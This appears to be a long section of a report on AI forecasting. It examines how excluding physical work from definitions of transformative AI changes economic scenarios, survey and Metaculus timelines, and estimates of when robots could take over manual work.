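### Scenarios that automate only cognitive work

Korinek and colleagues, whose paper the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, come closest to modeling the desk-only AI in an economy with real frictions. In their model, AI can affect cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4% of American workers, but it doesn't directly affect the rest, including electricians, cooks and cleaners. The cognitive group is broad, since it includes nurses and teachers. The paper weights tasks by 2024 pay. Its scenarios stop at the start of 2030 mainly because it leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

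| Outcome at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

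The scenarios have no probabilities attached. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* polled five groups, including economists and employees of AI companies. The median respondent in each group expects growth of 2.5% a year, close to the modest scenario.

In the extreme scenario, AI does only 30% of the economy's tasks, and people still take part in some of those. That is far below a 50% threshold, yet the economy grows at more than 15% a year, nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed, and 15% of GDP shifts from pay to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues describe these effects as transformative, which is hard to dispute. A definition that requires AI to do "most tasks" would not count them as transformative while they were happening.

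Automating desk work alone couldn't sustain that 15% growth. By the simple formula, making all of the cognitive group's work free would raise output at most about sevenfold, even if every displaced worker moved into other jobs. AI would reach that limit in a little over a decade if it kept adding as much to growth as it does at the start of 2030. Raising the limit would require machines that do physical work.

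Higher pay for physical work is a sign that it limits the economy. In the extreme scenario, an electrician's wage is about a third higher than it would have been without AI, because the rest of the economy has grown faster than the number of electricians. If wages adjust instantly, the increase is 70%.

The model also gives some reason to doubt Barnett's assumption that half of displaced workers would quickly move into manual jobs. Among unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found work between 2010 and 2019, 19% took a job outside those occupations, and among managers and professionals only about 10% did. In the extreme scenario, the employment and unemployment figures imply that other occupations absorb somewhat less than 40% of the lost cognitive jobs by 2030. More workers would presumably move later, since wages in those occupations would be rising and the alternative would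 be no job.

The share also changes in this model. Tasks that AI takes over completely account for about 16% of all spending on labor and capital in 2024. By 2030, their share falls to about 12% because they cost less, although AI does them more than twice as productively.

Science could in principle raise output without more physical work, so Karnofsky's definition tests for it separately. Korinek and colleagues find little effect by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would otherwise have been, partly because physical tasks also limit research. They say this is probably a lower bound because their model doesn't include better research leading to better AI.

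### Work that growth may not need

The ceilings so far rest on the assumption that all the remaining physical work is essential to the economy. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo questions this and divides work into bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, and supplementary work, which isn't. Formally, a task is a bottleneck if, whenever output grows without limit, either the amount of the task or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit.

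Wiring power stations and data centers looks like bottleneck work, since growth that depends on computing needs more of both. Restaurant cooking could well be supplementary. The economy might grow a thousandfold while serving the same number of restaurant meals, and the amount customers would pay for an extra meal might stay limited. The same craft can include both kinds of work, because rewiring an old cottage matters much less to growth than connecting a substation.

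In Restrepo's model, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work forever because the computing power that could replace them has better uses. He writes that "much of today's work may not be essential for future growth" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

This scenario assumes AI can already do all economically valuable work, including physical work, so it doesn't show that a desk-only AI could escape the ceilings. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds that if computing power grows without limit, the limit from scarce human labor is temporary unless some essential physical task would take an infinite amount of computing to automate.

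Supplementary work, which the economy can grow without automating, breaks the link in task-share definitions between how much work AI does and how much it changes the economy. If a large part of cooking, care and repair turns out to be supplementary, the share of tasks that machines do could level off at 60% or 70% while output grew far more than it did in the industrial revolution. Under a definition that required AI to do 90% of human work, that economy would never count as transformed.

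## Turning a task share into a date

A forecast of advanced AI gives the year when AI is expected to reach some threshold. If the threshold includes physical work, that year depends on robots as well as software. Comparing forecasts that count physical work with forecasts that don't should show how many years people expect robots to add, but few such forecasts differ only in that respect. The best-known gap, 69 years between two answers in the same survey of AI researchers, probably has little to do with physical work.

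### Half of knowledge work is not half of all work

Many forecasts for the next few years leave physical work out. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030. In the middle one, AI can do half of all knowledge work, mostly on its own. In the extreme one, it outperforms people at nearly every knowledge-work task.

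If knowledge work is the 54% of US working hours that Anthropic's robot study doesn't classify as physical, half of it by 2030 would be only 27% of all hours, well short of a 50% threshold. In the extreme scenario, AI can do nearly all knowledge work, or slightly under 54% of all hours, so it could pass the threshold by a few points around 2030. That date is based on what AI is able to do. Counting only the tasks that people actually do with AI, the same scenario reaches 30%.

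### "Every task" and "all occupations"

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The October 2023 survey included questions about two milestones that cover all human work.

High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The instructions for both questions were to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

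Both wordings include physical work, since "every task" covers wiring a house and "all occupations" covers electricians. Both set the threshold at 100% and use a cost standard, but neither requires anyone to have built or bought the machines. The instruction about human advantages excludes much of the work that customers want done in person.

The table gives the years by which the researchers' combined forecasts reach a 10% and a 50% chance. (The 2016 results come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers.)

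| Survey | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | All occupations, 10% | All occupations, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor are 69 years apart in the 2023 survey and were further apart in the earlier ones. This gap is puzzling because an occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so full automation of labor should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

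Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and that if the two phrases refer to the same event, it must be a framing effect. They suggest several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made respondents more cautious. Some may have read the occupations question as asking about adoption, despite the instruction not to. Others may have pictured physical manipulation when thinking about occupations but not tasks.

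There is some evidence against that last explanation. Just before the question about full automation, respondents named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automatable. The largest group of answers fell in computing and mathematics (91), followed by science (77), health care practitioners (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). Building trades, repair and cooking didn't make the top five. If robots had been the main reason for answering 2116, electricians and plumbers should have been popular choices. Some respondents may simply have named their own field, but most evidently weren't thinking of manual trades.

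The 69-year gap therefore looks more like a difference between imagining a typical task and imagining a whole job than a wait for robots. When people imagine a whole job, the part that is hardest to automate determines the date they give.

The form of the question also affects the date. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become 50% likely, and the rest estimated the probability of reaching it within fixed periods such as 10 or 20 years. For the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, the first format gave a 50% date of 2040 (17 years away) and the second gave 2057 (34 years away).

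AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers about tasks and occupations. In the pooled results, the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and a quarter of the experts give a 1% chance or less by 2048. Pooling avoids choosing between the two questions, but it averages two inconsistent sets of answers, and the 20% and 80% dates are 55 years apart.

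An earlier survey, from 2019, used a task-share definition that someone could check against data. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) sets the threshold at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which it defines as all the tasks in O\*NET, and requires machines to beat the median person paid to do each task in 2019. It excludes tasks that law or culture reserves for people. The definition includes physical work because O\*NET does. An AI that could do only the 34% of O\*NET tasks that Epoch AI labeled as remote would fall far short of the threshold.

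### Wiring a house or proving a theorem

Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 individual tasks, and these answers are better evidence of what researchers expected from robots. They counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced AI labs could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. About 250 people gave estimates for each task.

| Task | Kind | Years from 2023 to a 50% chance |
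|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | Physical | 10 or less |
| Assemble any LEGO set with ordinary robot hardware | Physical | 10 or less |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | Desk | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | Physical | 17 |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | Desk | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | Desk | 22 |
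| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | Desk | 27 |

In 2023, AI researchers expected machines to be able to do some physical work before some research. They thought a machine would probably be able to wire a house by 2040, write a good machine-learning paper by 2042, and solve something like a Millennium Prize problem by 2050.

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found that robots had significant limits even in connecting cables inside a PC in a laboratory, so they still looked a long way from wiring a house. The wiring item is also easier than much of an electrician's work, because the walls of a new home are still open and contain no old cables.

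Laundry folding is closer to being automated. Robots have folded basic items in laboratories and towels for paying clients. But the survey item requires the speed of a shop employee, and robots are typically three to ten times slower than people.

Predictions about robots have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) plots published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive, and summarizes the pattern as "always about a decade away". In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said that the real market for personal robots was ten years off. In 2005 South Korea's information minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. People probably remember and quote bold predictions more than cautious ones, so the plot may exaggerate the bias. Still, a forecast of laundry robots within ten years fits the pattern, which is a reason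 to doubt it.

### Newer surveys

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of Anthropic's staff think AI could handle 80% or more of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of US workers think the same about their own jobs.

Some of that difference comes from people's jobs. People at an AI company mostly work at computers, while 46% of American working hours go to physical work. An electrician who is sure that AI will master all desk work by 2030 should still answer no.

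This can't explain most of the gap, though. By Dingel and Neiman's count, people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. If half of the workers in those jobs had answered as Anthropic's staff did, about 19% of all workers would have said yes, nearly four times the actual figure. The gap is also wide on a question that doesn't depend on the respondent's job. Among the staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

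The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts called LEAP. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matches a "rapid" scenario. The institute changed its report to use this wording after a critic objected that it had presented the figure as the probability of that scenario. The two differ because someone could be certain the rapid scenario won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to say it has.

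Economists expect employment to change more slowly than AI's abilities. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports forecasts from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* for the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one. That share was 62.6% in 2025. The median economist expects it to be 55% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow.

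The economists ranked clerical workers, assemblers and machine operators among the occupations they expected to do worst up to 2030. Assemblers and machine operators do physical work, but at fixed stations in factories, where robots perform best. For estimating dates, separating factory work from other physical work is more useful than separating physical from cognitive work, because factory work could be automated decades before other physical work.

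### Two questions on Metaculus

Two questions on the forecasting website Metaculus seem well suited to measuring how much a robotics requirement delays the forecast date, because one includes such a requirement and the other doesn't. The one that does, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), asks when a single software system will meet four conditions. Its author, Matthew Barnett, later estimated the share of remote tasks for Epoch AI. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio. Longterm Wiki lists the other conditions as high scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and APPS, a programming test, along with robotic capabilities. To meet the robotics condition, the system must assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

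Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has easier conditions, all of which a system could meet on a computer. According to The Decoder, they include exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge and solving, from pictures, the math section of the SAT, a US college admission test.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI, median | General AI, median |
|---|---|---|
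| 2020 | Not given here | 2062 |
| Late 2024 | December 2026 | 2032 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In July 2026, the latest date for which both medians are available, Metaculus forecasters' median date for general AI was about three years after their median date for weakly general AI. The gap had been about six years in October 2025.

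The three-year delay can't be attributed to robots alone, because the general question also requires more expert knowledge, better programming and passing a harder Turing test. Longterm Wiki notes that models such as GPT-4o and o3 fell short on both robotics and coding. Models have since become much better at coding, so robots may account for a larger share of the remaining gap.

The robotics condition is also much easier to meet than a task-share threshold. Assembling a model car takes fine hand control, but the parts lie on a table and the instructions are complete. A system that did it in one public test would satisfy the condition even if it cost a thousand times as much as a person. The same system might be unable to wire a house, so a median of 2030 is very weak evidence of when robots will do most craft work.

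The forecasts also move substantially even when the wording stays the same. In February 2025, Metaculus's median date for general AI was April 2030. It moved more than three years later by that October, then almost three years earlier by the following July. These swings are as large as the current gap between the two questions. The median for weakly general AI once fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Although AI has improved a lot since then, the median has moved later, to September 2027, probably because one system has to meet every condition, including the odd ones.

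### Multiplying in a probability for robots

Some forecasts include robots as an explicit step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which defined AGI as AI that can learn to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" for no more than roughly what people cost. They took this to require AI already in large-scale use. Self-driving vehicles that replaced every human driver would not meet the definition by themselves.

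They list ten things that must all happen by 2043 and give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, quality robots | 60% |
| Much greater production of chips and power | 46% |
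| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Leaving out the step for robots, which removes physical work from the definition, raises the result to 0.67% (0.4% ÷ 0.6), still below 1%. Leaving out the step for running costs instead would raise it to 2.5%, so on these numbers running costs are a much greater obstacle than robots.

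The robot step changes the total by more percentage points for someone who is confident about the software. If the first three steps are certain, the total is 10.4% with the robot step and 17.3% without it. If chips and power are certain too, the totals are 22.6% and 37.7%. Whether a definition counts physical work therefore matters much more to a forecaster who thinks AI will almost certainly master desk work at low cost.

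Deleting one factor probably understates the effect of narrowing the scope. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the other nine steps for an AI that does nearly all tasks. An AI that does only desk work might need less computing power and fewer chips, and it wouldn't have to learn physical skills, so several of the other probabilities should rise too. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, but argue that all ten steps are necessary and that they made each probability properly conditional on the others.

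### Extrapolating from what robots can do now

The surveys and forecasts don't explicitly state the share of physical work, but Anthropic's robot study makes it possible to calculate a date from that share. Physical work makes up 46% of US working hours, including 12 percentage points that robots still can't do in any setting. That remainder has been shrinking by about 2% a year.

Suppose that AI takes over all non-physical work immediately and that robots continue at this rate. The share of hours that machines still can't do after t years is

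remaining share = 12% × 0.98ᵗ

A share that starts at 12% and shrinks by 2% of its value each year reaches a share x after ln(12% ÷ x) ÷ 0.0202 years, where 0.0202 is −ln(0.98). For x = 5%, this is 0.875 ÷ 0.0202, or about 43 years.

| Threshold | Physical work that robots must be able to do, in points of total hours | Years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 0 |
| 80% | 26 (they can do 34 now) | 0 |
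| 90% | 36 | 9 |
| 95% | 41 | 43 |
| 99% | 45 | 123 |

A 50% threshold can be met without robots, because non-physical work alone is 54% of hours. Above 88%, each further step takes longer, so a 90% threshold is met in about 2035 and a 99% threshold in about 2149. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about AI and robots could therefore give dates more than a century apart if one reads "nearly all" as 90% and the other as 99%.

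### The same calculation with cost as the standard

Definitions such as Karnofsky's and "Replacement AI" require machines to be as cheap as people, and by that standard robots add only 0.3 percentage points today. If robot prices keep falling by the 3% a year that 최 reports, robots will be competitive for 10% of hours in 40 years. The desk-only AI and robots together would then do 64% of the work in 2066, up from 54.3% now. That combination already passes a 50% threshold, but it wouldn't reach 80% by 2066. Reaching 90% would require robots to be competitive for 36% of hours, more than three times the projected share.

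After 40 years of 3% annual price declines, robots would cost about 30% of what they do now (0.97⁴⁰). If the share of work in which robots are competitive depends only on their price, it would reach the same level sooner if prices fell faster.

| Yearly fall in robot prices | Years until robots are competitive for 10% of hours |
|---|---|
| 3% | 40 |
| 5% | 24 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | 5 to 6 |

Automating a welder's whole job costs about five times as much as employing the welder. If that cost fell 3% a year, it would match today's wage after about 53 years. If it fell 10% a year, it would take about 15. Both figures assume that installation and supervision get cheaper as fast as the robots do, which is optimistic because people do much of that work.

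### Which assumptions matter most

The yearly rate has the most obvious effect on the capability dates.

| Share of the remaining physical work that robots master each year | Years to 90% | Years to 95% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 87 | 247 |
| 2% | 9 | 43 | 123 |
| 5% | 4 | 17 | 48 |
| 10% | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 11 |

Even if robots could do none of today's physical work 50 years ago, the fall from 46 points to 12 has averaged only about 2.7% a year. The rates in the bottom three rows would therefore be a clear break from the past half-century.

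At high thresholds, the date depends as much on the shape of the curve as on the rate. The calculation assumes that robots master 2% of the remaining work each year, so progress slows as less remains. If they instead mastered a constant 0.24 percentage points of total hours each year, they would reach the 90% threshold after eight years, almost the same as before, but would reach 99% after 46 years instead of 123. The data don't favor either shape. The last few points might be the hardest because they involve things like corroded bolts and old houses, or a robot good enough to do general repair might be able to do nearly everything else too.

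The assumption that AI does all non-physical work is also questionable, because at least eight of the 54 points are work that neither language models nor robots do now, much of it highly interpersonal. The next table keeps the 2% rate and shows three ways of treating those eight points.

| Treatment of the eight points | Years to 90% | Years to 95% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does them | 9 | 43 | 123 |
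| They don't count as work in scope | 13 | 47 | 127 |
| Only people ever do them | 89 | Never | Never |

Grace et al. and *Forecasting AI Progress* both avoid the last row by telling respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage or a requirement. Without such an exception, machines may be unable to meet a threshold of "90% of all work" for most of a century, however good robots become.

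Counting 34 points as work that robots can already do is the most generous part of the calculation, because the robots often need a place designed for them. Suppose, for illustration, that robots can do half of that work only in such places and that people do it elsewhere. Machines then can't do 29 points of the hours that count, and at 2% a year the 90% threshold is 53 years away instead of nine. This assumption matters most for the crafts, since electricians and repairers rarely work in buildings arranged for robots.

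Even the result for the 50% threshold depends on earlier choices. It holds because 54% of hours are non-physical, only four points above the threshold. Epoch AI's method, which counts O\*NET's task statements equally and accepts only remote ones, puts the desk-only AI at 34%, so robots or in-person software would have to supply the other 16 points. The calculation also keeps everyone's hours as they are in 2026. If displaced office workers became electricians and carers, physical work would make up a larger share of the hours that people still work, and a definition based on the current economy would become harder to meet.

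At the 2% rate, robots would take about 34 years, until around 2060, to become able to do half of the general repair work they can't do now. But that rate comes from decades in which people did almost all of the research on robots, and an AI that can do every desk task could do much of that research itself.

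## Judging whether cognitive automation would speed up robots

Leaving physical work out of a definition matters little if AI that does all desk work would soon lead to machines that do manual work. The automation of desk work and of manual work might then be only a year or two apart. Metaculus's median forecast for general AI has moved by more than that within a single year. If robots took another 30 years, anyone who had planned for the end of human work would instead find most people working in jobs like cooking, building and nursing.

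People who expect a short gap give three reasons. AI researchers could improve the software that controls robots, general AI models could operate the robots themselves, and robots could build more robots until they were plentiful and cheap.

### How much faster research could go

Much of robotics research is desk work, such as writing training code, building simulators and working out why a robot dropped something. An accurate simulator would give robots huge amounts of inexpensive practice, and building one mainly takes programming and physics. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* explains that robots can currently practice thousands of times faster in simulation, but friction, soft materials or odd lighting can make them fail in a real room at tasks that are easy in simulation.

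Other research is limited by the time it takes to work on the hardware. Somebody has to build a new hand, run it until it breaks and try it in enough buildings. If this physical work takes up half the time needed to improve a robot, even infinitely fast desk work would only double the pace, and the 43 years calculated earlier for a 95% threshold would become about 22. If physical work took a tenth of the time, the pace would rise tenfold and the wait would be about four years. Nobody seems to have measured this fraction, though the length of the wait depends heavily on it. A laboratory can also shorten the physical part by running many robots at once, if it can afford them.

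### An economy that builds robots

Some writers expect an "industrial explosion", in which machines run the mines, factories and building sites that make more machines, so that output grows about as fast as the machines can copy themselves. They count operating machines from a distance as remote work. People already fly drones, drive cranes and perform surgery this way. A person can usually cope with an unfamiliar machine after a few hours and work well with it after some months. They argue that an AI that can do everything a remote worker does should be able to learn the same way.

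The step from cognitive automation to faster progress in robotics depends on what counts as remote work. If driving a crane by camera counts, an AI that can do all remote work can operate machines by definition. Most definitions that leave out physical work require less. An AI could match the median adult at most cognitive tasks, as Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI" does, and still be very bad at judging how a cable will bend.

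The argument also leads to a different way of weighting occupations. One advocate took the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and replaced human workers with the chips and robots that could do their jobs. Machines need electricity, parts and repairs rather than meals, schools and clinics, so an economy that existed only to build more robots would have no use for waiters, teachers, doctors or lawyers. Nearly all its work would be in construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry.

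Suppose a town has ten cooks, six teachers, two electricians and two welders. Electricians hold 10% of its jobs. In a robot-building economy, the cooks and teachers would drop out because machines don't need food or schooling, and electricians would hold half of the remaining jobs. Weighting jobs by today's wages doesn't capture this shift, because those wages reflect what customers buy now. It gives cooks more weight than electricians, even though the robot-building economy doesn't need cooks.

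The advocate then used O\*NET to sort the work of this economy by what a machine would need in order to do it. The table also shows the advocate's rough division of the hands-on work between factories, outdoor sites and repair.

| What the work takes | Approximate share of labor |
|---|---|
| Nothing physical: a remote worker could do it, or the new economy doesn't need it | 53% |
| Operating a vehicle or machine, such as a crane | 6% |
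| Reading instruments and inspecting things | 8% |
| Hands and movement, in factories | 16.5% |
| Hands and movement, outdoors | 10.5% |
| Hands and movement, in maintenance and repair | 6% |

The non-physical share is almost the same as the 54% of US working hours in Anthropic's study, so this weighting hardly changes how a desk-only AI measures against a 50% threshold. It mainly changes the makeup of the physical share. Cooking and care drop out, and half of the hands-on work is in factories, where robots already do best. Machines that did everything except maintenance and repair would reach 94%, passing a 90% threshold.

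This weighting is a poor measure of human work because it ignores most of what people do and buy. It suits Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution much better, because it counts the jobs that industrial growth depends on. The percentages are still one person's classification, and the advocate judged construction as a whole without grading each task.

The advocate also guesses that today's machines could not do a few percent of tasks even with a very capable AI controlling them. The hardest are routing flexible cables and working by feel out of sight, both of which electricians do.

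### Language models at the controls

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether language models could control a range of simulated robots and one real robot dog. The results depended as much on how the model controlled the robot as on which model it was. Models that chose each movement of a robot arm themselves completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Models did far better when they supervised a pretrained robot controller, a separate network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. On familiar tasks, though, the controller did better without a language model supervising it.

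The supervisor became useful on tasks the controller couldn't do alone. On three new tasks of this kind, the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in a significant share of attempts. In the short-gap argument, a general AI would have roughly this role, handling unfamiliar situations while faster software moves the joints.

That division of labor is necessary because language models are slow. Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models issued only 0.2 to 0.4, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while each model decided what to do. They couldn't pause the real robot dog. None of the models got it around a loop of office corridors, and in one run it caught its leg in a small trash can and dragged the can for a couple of meters.

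Three months later, newer models did better in a simulated contest called RoboColiseum. According to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, general models beat specialized robot software at following instructions and understanding space. All four general models lost to a specialized model at more complex handling, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the researchers told it to use the handles, then lifted it without trouble.

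In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced a task five times, kept only its own notes and code, and then tried it in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

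The models failed mostly at ordinary housework. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into a washing machine. The July and November tests used different controls, so the improvement between them isn't all due to better models. Both were mainly simulations, which leave out some of what makes real objects difficult to handle.

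*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Playground, gives the strongest evidence of rapid progress in robot software. Playground ranks systems by the odds that one outscores another on the same test. The top system's odds of outscoring a fixed older system rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. Language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed only for robots.

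However, a system's odds of beating an older one don't measure the share of work it can do. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months. In a test with real robots, the top language model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing, which would pay an average US electrician for more than three hours.

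If the recent three-month pace continued for another year, the model would finish nine in ten of those tasks, and each would take about three minutes and cost $12. At the pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter of them. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and two models released within days of each other account for much of the rise.

Playground also checked whether skill with robots comes from general ability. Across 21 language models, better programmers usually controlled robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But Astra controls robots far better than its programming skill predicts, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is a much better programmer than its predecessor and only slightly better with robots. Playground believes that some labs have trained their newest models specifically for robots. If so, skill with robots doesn't come automatically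 with desk skills, but a lab that works on it can apparently make rapid gains within months.

### Holson's challenge

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025), the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 household tasks that he thought would require new robotics techniques, from folding an inside-out T-shirt to peeling an orange by hand. He pointed out that robots had little sense of force or touch, could do little more with their fingers than open and close them, and were accurate only to about 1 to 3 cm. He expected it to be three to ten years before a robot could hang up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out.

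Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The test's creator had expected the hardest ones to take a year or more. The company's average success rate on such tasks was 52%. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that most tasks needed less than nine hours of new training data. The robot could not do the dress shirt task because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it could peel the orange only with a tool, which broke the rules.

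In April 2026 a Chinese company, Xingdong Era, claimed that its robot had peeled an orange with its hands alone (GMT8 Press, *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics*, 2026). So at least one task that had seemed to need better hardware apparently took only a few more months.

This is good evidence that experts can underestimate robots, but the challenge set a low bar for automation. An entry needed one uncut video of a robot working by itself, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took. Holson warned that the same robot might fail with a different sock, table or lighting, and that each step toward more general skill seems to take about ten times as much data. He cut his estimate of the time until home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

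Physical Intelligence also tested a standard vision-language model without the company's earlier robot training. The model got the same data for each task but completed none of them. In December 2025, general knowledge could not replace experience with robots, but this may no longer hold, because newer language models have since done much better in other tests.

### Can robots learn without touch?

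The best-known case for a long gap comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025. He expects the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. (Brooks and Holson work at the same robotics company, which sells robots on wheels.)

Brooks argues that companies training robots on videos of human hands are collecting the wrong data. Machine learning has succeeded with sound, pictures and text, which engineers had long experience of recording and sending. Speech recognition, for example, doesn't learn from raw sound. Engineers first cut the sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods they had developed to make speech understandable over the telephone. They have almost no such experience with touch, which nobody knows how to store and replay.

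A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors in its hairless skin, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment Brooks describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

According to Holson, Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors and work entirely from cameras, some close to the gripper. When such a robot spreads peanut butter, it can see the knife push into the bread and judge the force from that. Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter and turning a key would both need force sensing, and these results count against that view.

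Brooks could still be right about harder work, because some of it is done where cameras can't see. One reader of his essay pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that she couldn't do many manual jobs, and gave the example of reaching into a bag and picking out the right object by feel. Electricians often work by feel inside a wall or behind a junction box.

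Advocates of the industrial explosion reply that much of this work can be eliminated through better design. People with simple hook prostheses weld and work in construction, and a new factory can have cable runs that a machine can reach and self-aligning connectors. Brooks mainly objects to a different claim, that humanoids will take over existing jobs without any change to how the work is done. The two positions conflict more over old houses, which people won't redesign for robots, than over new factories.

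### Enough robots, safe enough to work near people

Even perfect control software would need robot hardware. Humanoids for light work are already fairly cheap, with list prices of $13,500 for Unitree's G1 and $20,000 for 1X's NEO. A robot strong and durable enough for construction would probably cost more, and its owner would also pay for computing, repairs and supervision. Those running costs help explain why Anthropic found robots cost-competitive for so few tasks.

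Factory capacity is a bigger problem. Physical work takes up 46% of US working hours, or roughly 71 million full-time jobs if everyone works the same hours. The humanoid makers Figure and 1X have each opened a factory that can make about 10,000 robots a year. If combined production started at 20,000 a year and each robot replaced one worker, making 71 million would take about 12 years if production doubled every year, or eight if it tripled. Matching the number of US electricians would take five or six years at the slower rate, if every robot went into that trade.

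Using robots to build robots, or converting car plants to make them, could shorten this delay. The advocate of the industrial explosion who weighted the trades expects a shortage of machines to delay growth by several years, but not much longer. Trade policy could add to the delay. China makes most of the world's humanoids, and in July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission announced a ban on importing new foreign-made ones (Fortune, 2026). Robots could therefore become cheap enough to replace tradespeople in one country years before another.

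Safety rules may matter more for repair work than for factories, where a fence can separate robots from people. A walking humanoid keeps its balance by moving its heavy limbs very fast, and it can injure anyone nearby when it falls. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size humanoid. He calculates that doubling a robot's size in every direction multiplies the energy involved by at least eight, so evidence that small humanoids are safe doesn't show that large ones are.

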